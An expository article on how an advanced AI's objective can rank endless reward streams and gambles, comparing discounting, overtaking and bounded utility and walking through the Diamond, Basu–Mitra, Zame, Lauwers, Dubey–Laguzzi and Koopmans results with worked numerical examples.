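# Bounded, discounted or overtaking objectives for advanced AI

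## What an objective for an unending future has to decide

An objective is the standard by which an agent ranks the possible results of its actions. A chess program can have a simple one, because every game ends and a win beats a draw. An AI system that manages a pension fund or runs a laboratory may have no fixed end point. Its designers need an objective that can compare futures of any length, including endless ones, and gambles whose prizes may have no upper limit. The three main candidates are discounting, overtaking and bounding. Discounting gives later periods less weight. Overtaking compares running totals and favours the future whose total eventually stays ahead. Bounding limits the value that any future can have. Economists have studied endless futures since Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, though they usually consider generations of people where an AI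 researcher would consider time steps. The problem of unlimited prizes comes from an older subject, the theory of choice under risk.

### Streams, prospects and expected utility

Suppose time comes in periods, which may be years or the steps of a computer program. One-period utility is a number for how good a single period is, and a utility stream is the endless list of these numbers, such as 10, 1, 1, 1 and so on. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback, one-period utility is the reward at one step. Overall utility is a single number for how good a whole history is. If a task has a final step, the simplest overall utility is the sum of the rewards, called the "return" in course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020). Without a final step, that sum may never settle on a finite number.

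An agent seldom knows which history its action will bring about, so it chooses between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' overall utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a prospect with a one-in-four chance of utility 80, and otherwise utility 0, has an expected utility of 20.

The standard case for maximising this average is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates it for learning agents. The theorem sets four conditions on an agent's preferences between prospects. The agent prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing two prospects with a third in the same proportion does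 not change their order (independence). For any prospect that lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good (continuity). Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks prospects in the same order, and that function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem leaves the shape of overall utility open, since a plain sum, a discounted sum and a capped sum are all consistent with it. Bowling and colleagues also state it only for histories of finite length and prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. The first restriction excludes endless streams, and the second excludes most of the gambles that cause problems for unlimited utility.

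### One pair of streams, three verdicts

Stream A gives 10 in the first period and 1 in every later period, while stream B gives 0 first and 2 in every later period. An agent that picks A gains 10 units at once but gives up one unit in every later period. The table scores both streams in three ways, where S is the plain running total.

| Periods counted | Plain total S: A, B | Discounted at 0.9: A, B | 1 − e^(−S/100): A, B |
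|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 0.095, 0 |
| 11 | 20, 20 | 15.9, 11.7 | 0.181, 0.181 |
| 12 | 21, 22 | 16.2, 12.4 | 0.189, 0.197 |
| 100 | 109, 198 | 19.0, 18.0 | 0.664, 0.862 |
| all, without end | no limit, no limit | 19, 18 | 1, 1 |

Discounting multiplies value by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. At γ = 0.9 the weights on the second, third and later periods are 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they add up to 9. Stream A therefore scores 10 + 9 = 19, B scores 2 × 9 = 18, and the agent picks A. At γ = 0.95 the later weights add up to 19, so A scores 29, B scores 38, and the agent picks B. The two streams tie when γ is 10/11, or about 0.909.

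The overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if its running total is higher from some date on. After n periods, stream A has collected n + 9 and stream B has collected 2n − 2. They are level at 20 after the eleventh period. B leads by 22 to 21 after the twelfth and stays ahead from then on, so the criterion ranks B above A.

The capped function 1 − e^(−S/100) starts at 0 and climbs towards 1 as the undiscounted total S grows. Both streams' totals grow without limit, so both get the maximum value and tie. An agent with this objective would also be indifferent between B and a stream that yields a thousandth of a unit per period. The tie appears only in the last row. At every finite length, the capped function ranks the streams in the same order as the undiscounted total, because it always rises when S rises.

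### Why endlessness matters in a world that ends

Nothing lasts forever, but removing the last row for that reason would not remove the difficulty. An agent that knew it would stop after ten periods could add up the two columns, find 19 for A and 18 for B, and choose A. If it knew it would stop after twelve, it would choose B. An agent that doesn't know when it will stop faces one such comparison for every possible length, and the comparisons don't all favor the same option. It needs a rule that turns them into a single choice, and such a rule does the same job as a ranking of endless streams.

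Bowling and colleagues handle this by comparing only finite histories. They count one policy (a rule for choosing actions) as at least as good as another if there is some length N such that, for every length from N on, the histories it tends to produce are at least as good as the other's. They present this as one simple device among several. When histories are compared by their plain totals, this method selects B.

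Another way to compare endless streams is to weight each generation by the probability that it will exist. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) do this in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, treating an endless stream as what would happen if extinction never came. If each period has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, the expected plain totals of A and B are 19 and 18, the same as their discounted scores. Here 0.9 is an estimate of the chance of survival, which evidence can correct, rather than a preference for early rewards. The same probability also breaks the tie under the capped function, whose expected value is about 0.170 for A and 0.151 for B.

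Expected totals can be infinite even if the world is certain to end. If the chance of reaching period t is 1/t, an end is certain, but the expected number of periods is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and the expected totals of A and B grow with it. To keep expected total utility finite, Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that the expected number of people who ever live is finite and that each person's utility has both an upper and a lower limit. If the population is growing, the first assumption holds only if the risk of extinction builds up fast enough to outweigh the growth. They also consider a positive probability that extinction never comes. The endless stream is then a possible outcome, and the objective has to give it a value.

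An older and more modest idea, which Chichilnisky and colleagues trace to Hammond and Mirrlees in 1973, is to look only for an "agreeable" plan instead of a complete ranking. A plan is agreeable if the loss from not knowing the true horizon in advance shrinks to zero as the notice of that horizon gets longer, so that nobody will much regret the plan.

### Ranking streams and ranking gambles

The table covers only streams that the agent would get for certain, and ranking those does not settle how to rank risky prospects. The plain total and the capped function put all certain outcomes in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. For example, an agent might have to choose between a plain total of 100 for sure and an even chance of 250 or 0. The gamble has an expected plain total of 125, so an agent that maximises the expected plain total takes it. The expected value of the capped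 function is 0.632 for the sure thing and 0.459 for the gamble, so an agent that maximises that value declines. *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) distinguishes expected value from expected utility, where utility can be any increasing function of value.

Research on planning algorithms makes the same separation. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) treats how to score an endless run and how to judge the spread of possible scores as independent choices. A run can be scored by its total reward, its discounted sum or its long-run average. The spread can be judged by the plain expectation, by the expectation minus a penalty for variance, or by "entropic risk", which takes the average of an exponential function of the score. With its parameter set to −1/100, entropic risk ranks gambles over finite totals exactly as 1 − e^(−S/100) does.

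The two questions differ more for endless streams, because a criterion may rank the streams without measuring how much better one is than another. Wilkinson compares the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … with a gamble that has an even chance of giving 2 forever or 0 forever. Of the three streams, 2 forever is clearly the best and 0 forever the worst, but calculating an expectation requires the sizes of the differences between them, which are infinite. Several philosophers, including Nick Bostrom, have proposed averaging the gamble's possible values in each period. The gamble then becomes 1, 1, 1, …, which is better than the alternating stream. Wilkinson rejects this method, arguing that it violates several principles of decision theory, and builds a replacement from the expected differences between outcomes.

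The second question also remains when totals are finite. A prospect with infinitely many possible outcomes can have no expected value, even if the value of each outcome is finite. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution of this kind over how good the future will be.

### A limit on each period and a limit on the whole

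The word "bounded" can be confusing because it can describe either one-period utility or overall utility. The models of Latha and colleagues have finitely many states and actions, so every reward lies between some −R and R, but the total reward of an endless run can still be infinite. For the total-reward objective, they have to exclude negative rewards so that the total always has a definite value. In streams A and B, no period is ever worth more than 10, yet both totals grow without limit. Clipping rewards at 10 therefore doesn't limit how much an undiscounted agent can gain by running longer.

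Discounting turns the first kind of limit into the second. If no period is worth more than 10 and γ is 0.9, no stream can score more than 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. This is because the total contribution of all rewards after step n shrinks to zero as n grows, a fact that *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses in a proof. Both the per-period limit and discounting are necessary. If one-period utility grows by 12 percent per period, the discounted sum is infinite even with a factor of 0.9, since 0.9 × 1.12 is slightly more than 1.

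A cap on the total, by contrast, lets a single period be worth any amount. Under 1 − e^(−S/100), a period worth 1,000 already brings the agent to 0.99995, and one worth a million could add almost nothing more. This is the kind of limit that bears on Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an astronomically large reward dictates the agent's choice.

The two approaches are more similar than they appear. Bowling and colleagues show that, with one further axiom, the overall utility of a history equals the reward of its first step plus a discount factor times the utility of the rest, where the factor may differ from step to step. The exponential cap has this form as long as rewards are not negative. A step worth x contributes 1 − e^(−x/100) and multiplies the utility of everything after it by e^(−x/100). A step worth 10 thus reduces the value of what follows by about a tenth, and a step worth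 nothing does not reduce it at all. An agent with this objective therefore loses nothing by waiting, because later gains lose value only when it has already collected earlier ones.

### Two conditions on a ranking

Economists test criteria for streams against conditions that seem hard to reject, two of which recur throughout the subject. Finite anonymity requires that swapping the values of finitely many periods leave a stream equally good. Swapping the first two entries of A turns 10, 1, 1, 1, … into 1, 10, 1, 1, …, which should be neither better nor worse. If the periods are generations, the condition expresses equal treatment of people born at different times. If they are an AI's time steps, it requires only that a change of date not matter, which sounds weaker, and a designer might reasonably reject it. Discounting at 0.9 violates the condition because the first stream is worth 19 and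 the second 18.1. Under overtaking, the two running totals are equal from the second period on, so neither stream beats the other.

Strong Pareto requires that a stream become strictly better when the value of at least one period rises and none falls. If only the 10 in A changes to 11, the new stream should therefore rank above A. It does under discounting, where its value is 20 and A's is 19, and under overtaking, where its running total stays one unit ahead forever. The capped total fails this test because both streams already have the maximum value of 1.

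Overtaking passes both tests but leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, propose a criterion that can compare more of them, but no refinement can close the gap with an explicit formula. According to Asheim (2010), in *Intergenerational Equity*, we must either accept an incomplete ranking or give up equal treatment or sensitivity to each generation. Criteria that assign every stream a real number face a stricter limit. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) recounts Basu and Mitra's 2003 proof that no such criterion can satisfy both conditions once one-period utility can take a sufficiently rich set of values.

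## Why no numerical objective can treat all times equally

In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete, continuous ranking of endless streams can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued criterion can satisfy both, even if it need not be continuous and each period can be worth only 0 or 1.

### Diamond's theorem

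In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) considered infinite streams whose one-period utilities can take any value from 0 to 1. He showed that no complete and transitive ranking of these streams satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity in the sup norm, a result he credited to Menahem Yaari.

The sup norm measures the distance between two streams as the largest gap between them in any single period. Raising a stream by 0.1 in one period moves it a distance of 0.1, and so does raising it by 0.1 in every period. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough move cannot reverse a strict preference. More exactly, if the distance between a sequence of streams and a stream x shrinks to zero, and every stream in the sequence is at least as good as y, then x must be at least as good as y. Likewise, if every stream in the sequence is at most as good as y, then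 x must be at most as good as y.

Continuity is a stronger condition than it sounds. The overtaking criterion ranks the stream 0, ε, ε, ε, … above 1, 0, 0, 0, … for every positive ε, because the running total of the ε stream eventually exceeds 1. As ε shrinks, that stream approaches 0, 0, 0, …, so continuity would make a stream of zeros at least as good as 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which strong Pareto forbids. Discounting at 0.9 avoids this conflict because the ε stream is worth 9ε and ranks below 1, 0, 0, 0, … once ε is less than 1/9.

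Diamond also used the product topology, in which a sequence of streams converges to x if it converges in each period separately. The conflict has a short proof here. The streams 1, 0, 0, …, then 0, 1, 0, …, then 0, 0, 1, … converge to the stream of zeros, because each period is eventually 0 and stays 0. Finite anonymity makes all of these streams equally good. Continuity would then make the stream of zeros as good as 1, 0, 0, …, which violates strong Pareto. A fair objection is that this topology already treats the far future as negligible. Under the sup norm, a unit in the millionth period is as far from zero as a unit in the first, so the theorem is more surprising there.

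One proof of Diamond's theorem for the sup norm uses numerical scores. Lauwers (2014) points out in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that every complete and continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto can be represented by a real-valued criterion. Compare a stream x with the constant streams c, c, c, …. By strong Pareto, the constant stream with c = 1 is at least as good as x, and the one with c = 0 is at most as good. As c rises from 0 to 1, continuity rules out a jump from "worse than x" to "better than x", so some constant stream must tie with x. By strong Pareto only one does, and its c can serve as the score of x. Basu and Mitra proved that no scoring of streams satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so Diamond's theorem follows.

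Their result also answers an objection to the continuity condition in Diamond's theorem. Lauwers notes that whether a ranking is continuous depends on how the distance between streams is defined. If any two different streams are a distance of 1 apart, every ranking is continuous and the condition rules nothing out. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity express something about value, but continuity is more of a technical convenience, so a critic of the theorem could have dropped it.

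### The proof with zeros and ones

Suppose that some criterion W assigns a real number to every stream of 0s and 1s and satisfies both conditions. Basu and Mitra derive a contradiction by constructing uncountably many pairs of streams. The two values W assigns to each pair would have to be the endpoints of an interval that overlaps none of the others, but the number line can hold only countably many such intervals.

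Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions strictly between 0 and 1, in any order. The table below uses 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 in period n if qₙ is less than r, and a 0 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, z(r) is better, so W(x(r)) is less than W(z(r)). Each r therefore gives an interval on the number line from W(x(r)) to W(z(r)).

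| Period (fraction) | 1 (1/2) | 2 (1/3) | 3 (2/3) | 4 (1/4) | 5 (3/4) | 6 (1/5) | 7 (2/5) | 8 (3/5) | 9 (4/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(0.35) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z(0.35) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z(0.35), periods 1 and 7 swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x(0.7) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

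Now take a number s larger than r. x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. We now show that x(s) is better than z(r), which puts the whole interval for s above the whole interval for r. Let u be the period in which z(r) has its extra 1.

If the fraction for period u is less than s, then x(s) also has a 1 there. In that case x(s) is at least as high as z(r) in every period and higher in infinitely many, so strong Pareto ranks it above z(r). The table shows this for r = 0.35 and s = 0.7.

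If the fraction for period u is s or more, then x(s) has a 0 in that period, and strong Pareto cannot compare x(s) with z(r) directly. But some period v has a fraction between r and s, so z(r) has a 0 there and x(s) has a 1. Swapping the entries of z(r) in periods u and v leaves its value unchanged, by finite anonymity, and the swapped stream is nowhere higher than x(s). Since x(s) still has infinitely many 1s that the swapped stream lacks, strong Pareto ranks x(s) higher. For r = 0.35 and s = 0.45, the swap moves the extra 1 from period 1 to period 7. The swapped stream then matches x(0.45) in all nine periods shown. The two first differ in period 14, whose fraction is 3/7, where x(0.45) has a 1 and the swapped stream has a 0.

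In both cases W(x(r)) < W(z(r)) < W(x(s)) < W(z(s)), so the intervals for r and s do not overlap. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, and intervals that don't overlap cannot share one. We could therefore use W to match each real number between 0 and 1 with a different fraction. But the fractions can be put in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so no such W exists.

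This argument does not involve adding up utilities, and it works with only two possible values per period. It also covers any larger set of values, because two of them can serve as 0 and 1.

Under discounting, the argument fails at the swap. With a discount factor of 0.5, the extra 1 in the first period of z(0.35) adds a full unit, while all the 1s that x(0.45) adds to x(0.35) come to about 0.016. So z(0.35) scores higher than x(0.45), and the two intervals overlap. Under the capped total, the argument fails one step earlier, because every x(r) has an infinite total, so x(r) and z(r) tie at the maximum and there are no intervals.

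The contradiction also depends on how many streams the criterion has to cover. If an agent only had to compare streams on a list, such as all the streams that a computer program can print, any complete ranking of them could be turned into numerical scores. The first stream on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and each stream's score is the total weight of the streams ranked below it. This method fails if each reward depends on a coin flip, because every stream of 0s and 1s is then a possible history, and no list contains them all.

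### Why a bound makes no difference

Bounding utility does not avoid this impossibility, though it can look like a remedy for the infinite totals that endless streams can produce. One-period utility in the proof never exceeds 1, so limiting the utility of each period changes nothing. Limiting overall utility does not help either, because the proof rules out every real-valued criterion, including bounded ones.

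A bound doesn't cause the problem, though, because one can squeeze any real-valued criterion into a bounded range without changing how it ranks any two streams. One function that does this is φ(a) = 1/2 + a/(2(1 + |a|)), which Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) apply to one-period values in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. It is strictly increasing and stays between 0 and 1, taking 0 to 0.5, 9 to 0.95 and 99 to 0.995. Streams A (10, then 1 forever) and B (0, then 2 forever) score 19 and 18 when discounted at 0.9. Applying φ to these totals gives 0.975 and about 0.974, so A still ranks higher. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity concern only how streams rank, so squeezing a criterion doesn't change whether it satisfies them.

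The plain total already assigns both A and B infinity, which is not a real number, and the cap only turns each infinity into 1. Their tie under the capped total is therefore not a counterexample, because the cap did not remove any difference between their totals.

Squeezing, like the cap on the plain total, can make an agent more cautious about gambles. A designer may have good reasons to want that caution, but treating all dates equally is not one of them.

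### Complete rankings without numbers

An agent could do without numbers if it had some other way to compare any two streams. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that there are complete and transitive rankings that satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, sketches the argument, which starts from a partial ranking where x ranks above y if rearranging finitely many entries of x can make it at least as high as y in every period and higher in at least one. A lemma by Edward Szpilrajn (1930) then extends this partial ranking to a complete one.

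The partial ranking leaves A and B unranked because A's 10 exceeds B's 2 wherever one moves it, while B is ahead by 2 to 1 in almost every other period. The lemma guarantees extensions that put A first and others that put B first, and the construction gives no reason to prefer either kind. Zame points out that if two streams are drawn at random, with each period's utility spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that the partial ranking compares them is zero. One stream would have to stay level or ahead in every period from some date on. Almost all of the complete ranking therefore comes from the lemma rather than from the two conditions.

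Szpilrajn's lemma relies on the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory that lets one pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for doing so. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no explicit description could replace it, and Zame and Luc Lauwers each confirmed a version of this conjecture.

Zame's argument uses probability. In the case of streams of 0s and 1s, suppose that the ranking is measurable, so that there is a definite probability that one random stream beats another, and generate both streams by flipping a fair coin. Rearranging finitely many entries of either stream never changes which one wins. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, an outcome unaffected by such rearrangements has probability 0 or 1. The two streams are equally likely to win, so neither probability can be 1. Both are therefore 0, and almost all pairs tie. Now take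 a random stream and switch its first entry between 0 and 1. The new stream is just as random as the old one, so both tie with a typical third stream and therefore with each other. But they differ only in the first entry, and strong Pareto ranks the one with the 1 higher. So the ranking cannot be measurable.

In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The full Axiom of Choice fails in this model, but the other standard axioms hold, along with a weaker choice principle that suffices for nearly all of classical analysis. No ranking of Svensson's kind exists in the model, so proving that one exists requires a stronger choice principle. Zame also shows that if a formula of set theory defines a ranking, the standard axioms cannot prove that the ranking satisfies both conditions, even with the Axiom of Choice.

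A preliminary theorem in Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* is false. It states that any ranking that treats dates equally leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict order. In a correction to the paper, Greinecker and Nielsen use a slight variation on Svensson's method to construct a counterexample, a complete ranking that strictly orders almost all pairs. The faulty step is valid for measurable rankings, and Zame's later proofs use it only for those, so the main results stand.

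The zero–one law also applies to agents that maximise expected utility, because their criterion must be measurable to have an expected value. If the rewards are independent coin flips and the criterion satisfies finite anonymity, the probability that a history scores above any given number is 0 or 1. Almost every history therefore gets the same score, and a long lucky or unlucky streak at the start makes no difference.

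Lauwers's *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (working paper 2009, journal version 2010) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Any infinite set of dates divides the calendar into blocks. The "odd" stream has 1s in the odd-numbered blocks and 0s elsewhere, and the "even" stream has 1s only in the even-numbered blocks. Lauwers asks whether the ranking puts the even stream above the odd one. If it does, deleting the earliest date from the set changes the answer to no, because the second block becomes the first and the two streams switch places, apart from a few early 1s that drop out. With similar deletions for the other cases, Lauwers shows that every infinite set of dates has an infinite subset with the opposite answer. The sets for which the answer is yes therefore form a non-Ramsey set, and Adrian Mathias had shown in 1977 that Solovay's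 model contains no such set.

Lauwers assumes only that a stream is better if infinitely many periods improve and none gets worse, which is weaker than strong Pareto. His result is therefore slightly stronger than Zame's for streams of 0s and 1s, but Zame's is stronger for utilities between 0 and 1.

A family of rankings that Lauwers describes illustrates what an explicit description would have to contain. Each ranking uses a collection of "decisive" sets of dates, and counts x as at least as good as y if the dates at which x has at least as large a running total form a decisive set. Every set that leaves out only finitely many dates is decisive, so B beats A, as under overtaking. Between the streams 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the first has the larger running total at every odd date and the second at every even date. The ranking can be complete only if either the odd dates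 or the even dates are decisive. The same holds for every way of dividing the dates into two sets: one of the two must be decisive. The overlap of any two decisive sets must also be decisive. The Axiom of Choice implies that such collections exist, but nobody can write one down. Lauwers cites Hermann Weyl's comparison of such proofs to news of a treasure without its location, and adds that nobody will ever find this one. A designer has to write the objective into a program, and so cannot use a ranking of this kind.

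### Weaker conditions on improvement

An explicit objective must give up completeness, finite anonymity or strong Pareto. Giving up completeness leads to criteria such as overtaking, and giving up finite anonymity leads to discounting, which Tjalling Koopmans derived from a set of axioms in 1960. Weakening strong Pareto allows an objective to be numerical and keep finite anonymity.

How much less depends on which improvements the criterion has to reward. Some conditions that economists have tried refer to the share of periods that improve. Among the first n periods, this share may swing up and down forever as n grows. The lower density is the lowest level the share keeps returning to, and the upper density is the highest. The table, based on results that Dubey and Laguzzi collect, lists the conditions from strongest to weakest.

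| A stream must be strictly better if no period is worse and … | One-period values for which a finitely anonymous real-valued criterion exists |
|---|---|
| at least one period is higher (strong Pareto) | no set of two or more values |
| infinitely many periods are higher | no set of two or more values |
| the higher periods have positive upper density | no set of two or more values |
| the higher periods have positive lower density | finite sets only |
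| the share of higher periods tends to 1 | finite sets only |
| all but finitely many periods are higher (almost weak Pareto) | sets with no subset ordered like the integers |
| every period is higher (weak Pareto) | sets with no subset ordered like the integers |

The second row comes from *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* by Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009). Their 2007 working paper of the same title showed that no real-valued criterion preserves the overtaking ranking. The third row comes from *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* by Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), who adapt the Basu–Mitra proof. A single extra 1 no longer has to count as an improvement, so they add infinitely many, at fractions that descend towards r. All but finitely many of these fractions lie below s, and a finite swap handles the rest.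 They also replace each period with a block of periods, long enough that the nth block makes up a share 1 − 1/n of all periods up to its end. The share of improved periods is therefore close to 1 each time an improved block ends.

Dubey and Laguzzi, in a paper dated October 2026, settle the case of almost weak Pareto. A finitely anonymous real-valued criterion can satisfy it if and only if the set of possible one-period values contains no subset ordered like the integers …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. That is, every non-empty subset must have a lowest or a highest member. All finite sets qualify, as do the positive integers and the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. The set of all integers fails, and so does the interval from 0 to 1, because φ maps the integers into that interval in the same order. Here too, boundedness does not determine whether such a criterion exists, since the positive integers qualify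 despite having no upper limit and the interval fails despite having limits at both ends.

Their proof constructs the criterion. If the possible values are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the criterion first counts the periods each stream spends at level 1, the lowest, and ranks the stream with fewer of them higher. If the counts are equal, it compares the periods at level 2, then at level 3, and so on. The count stops at the first level that occurs infinitely often, and higher levels are ignored. The stream 2, 3, 3, 3, … therefore ranks above 2, 2, 2, …, because neither has a 1 and the first has fewer 2s. Both rank above 1, 1000, 1000, 1000, …, which has one period at level 1. No gain in later periods, however large or lasting, can make up for one more period at the lowest level.

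Dubey and Laguzzi turn this ranking into numbers using a list of benchmark counts. They give the benchmarks weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a stream's score is the total weight of the benchmarks it equals or beats. One list is enough because any two streams that differ in rank do so after finitely many counts. The score lies between 0 and 1, so this is itself a bounded criterion. But the sizes of the scores mean little, because listing the benchmarks in another order changes the scores without changing the ranking of streams. Reordering could therefore change which gambles an agent takes.

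The cut-off determines which improvements the criterion ignores. Raising the first entry of 1, 2, 2, 2, … from 1 to 2 increases the score, but raising the first entry of 2, 2, 2, … to 3, or even to a million, does not. In general, a finite set of improvements increases the score only if at least one of the improved entries was originally below the lowest level that recurs forever. Some infinite sets of improvements also leave the score unchanged, since 2, 2, 2, … ties with 2, 1000, 2, 1000, …. If no level recurs forever, as in 1, 2, 3, 4, …, every improvement increases the score.

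The criterion does have a property that an agent acting over time would need, which economists call stationarity. If two streams start with the same value, removing that value from both doesn't change their order. An earlier criterion, which Dubey and Tapan Mitra published in 2011, lacks this property. It scores a stream by a weighted average of its greatest lower bound and its least upper bound. The streams 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … and 1/2, 3/4, 4/5, … get the same score, because both have bounds of 1/2 and 1. After the first period, the greatest lower bounds are 2/3 and 3/4, so the second stream scores higher. An agent with this objective could be indifferent between two plans, pick the first, and prefer the second one step later without having learned anything.

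Dubey and Laguzzi show that if the value set contains a copy of the integers, every complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto is non-constructive in Lauwers's sense. A designer therefore cannot write down such a ranking, let alone a numerical score. There is no value set for which a designer could write down the ranking but not a score.

### Rewards with finitely many values

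Many artificial agents receive only a few possible rewards, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The Basu–Mitra theorem applies fully to these agents, so no numerical objective can both increase with every additional success and be unaffected by when successes occur. But the weaker conditions are easiest for a numerical objective to meet when the set of possible rewards is finite.

Dubey and Laguzzi's criterion exists for any finite set of rewards. When the only rewards are success and failure, it ranks histories by how few failures they contain, and all histories with infinitely many failures tie at the bottom. An agent that fails once in every hundred steps, forever, therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds once in every hundred, and as one that never succeeds. The tie between the first two also follows from a stronger form of anonymity that the criterion satisfies, under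 which rearranging even infinitely many periods leaves a stream equally good. Both streams contain infinitely many successes and infinitely many failures, so a suitable rearrangement turns one into the other. Lauwers's 2014 survey uses the same pair to illustrate this condition. In any environment where the agent will keep failing occasionally whatever it does, all its options get the same score, so the objective cannot guide its choices.

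Criteria that meet the lower-density condition do better. Petri published an explicit formula for one in 2019. The lower limit of the running average, which scores the two agents at 0.99 and 0.01, also works. With finitely many possible rewards, any improvement is at least as large as the smallest gap between two of them, so improving a set of periods with positive lower density raises the long-run average by a definite amount. With infinitely many possible rewards, the improvements can shrink towards zero, and the average may not rise.

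However, no finite number of successes changes the average, so a million failures at the start don't lower the agent's score. No other numerical objective that treats all times equally avoids this problem completely. Dubey and colleagues showed that every finitely anonymous numerical objective fails to reward some improvement that turns infinitely many failures into successes and no success into a failure, even when the share of steps changed so far comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

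## Discounting the future

Discounting gives up finite anonymity to get a numerical score that rises with an improvement in any single period. The score is the sum Σ γ^t u(x_t), where γ is the discount factor, t counts periods of delay from 0 and u(x_t) is the utility of what happens in period t. Paul Samuelson wrote down the formula in 1937, and economists mostly defended it by pointing out that people are impatient. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a degree of impatience follows from conditions stated without reference to it.

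### Five postulates that lead to impatience

Koopmans started with a utility function over endless consumption streams and imposed five postulates on it. Fonseca, in *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, explains them roughly as follows:

1. Continuity: a small enough change in a stream changes its overall utility only slightly.
2. Sensitivity: at least one change in the first period alone makes a difference to overall utility.
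3. Non-complementarity: the ranking of options for the first period does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period.
4. Stationarity: removing a shared first value from two streams leaves their order unchanged.
5. Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

Sensitivity is much weaker than strong Pareto, but Fonseca interprets it ethically, as stopping a planner from ignoring the ruin of one generation just because it is only one period out of infinitely many. Under stationarity, the most disputed of the five, an agent that prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

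A simple case shows how these conditions produce impatience. Let P be the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … and Q the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and suppose that a 1 in the first period is better than a 0 when the rest of the stream is the same. P is a 1 followed by Q, and Q is a 0 followed by P. If Q were at least as good as P, then by stationarity a 1 followed by Q, which is P, would be at least as good as a 1 followed by P. But a 1 followed by P is better than a 0 followed by P, which is Q. P would then be better than Q, which contradicts the assumption. The agent must therefore prefer P, in which every 1 comes one period earlier.

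This preference alone doesn't violate finite anonymity, because turning P into Q takes infinitely many swaps. But suppose that swapping the first two entries of P didn't make it worse. By stationarity, swapping the next two as well wouldn't make it worse, and so on for any number of pairs. P would then be no better than a stream that follows Q for the swapped pairs and P from then on, however many pairs are swapped. If a sufficiently distant future cannot overturn a strict preference, this contradicts the fact that P is strictly better than Q. The first swap must therefore make the stream worse, which violates finite anonymity.

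The last step assumes that the agent already gives little weight to what happens in the remote future. *Recursive Utility* (Becker and Boyd, 2002) credits Koopmans with first noticing that continuity can contain such an assumption. Overtaking lacks this kind of continuity and avoids the conclusion. The postulates therefore show that a mild bias against the very distant future, together with stationarity, forces a preference for today over tomorrow, not that an agent with no bias against the future must become impatient.

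### From impatience to a geometric sum

The five postulates alone do not give the formula Σ γ^t u(x_t). Fonseca reaches it by assuming that overall utility is a sum over periods. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) instead derives the sum from preferences, using a condition called initial-tradeoff independence. Under this condition, if two streams differ only in their first two periods, their ranking does not depend on what the later periods contain.

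One can reasonably object to this condition when periods are generations. A planner might prefer 1, 6 and then 8 forever to 3, 3 and then 8 forever, because the first generation gives up 2 so that the second gains 3, and the second is still worse off than everyone after it. If the later generations get 3 instead of 8, the same sacrifice leaves the first generation worse off than everyone else and the second better off than everyone else. A planner who cares about equality could approve the first sacrifice and reject the second, but the condition forbids this combination.

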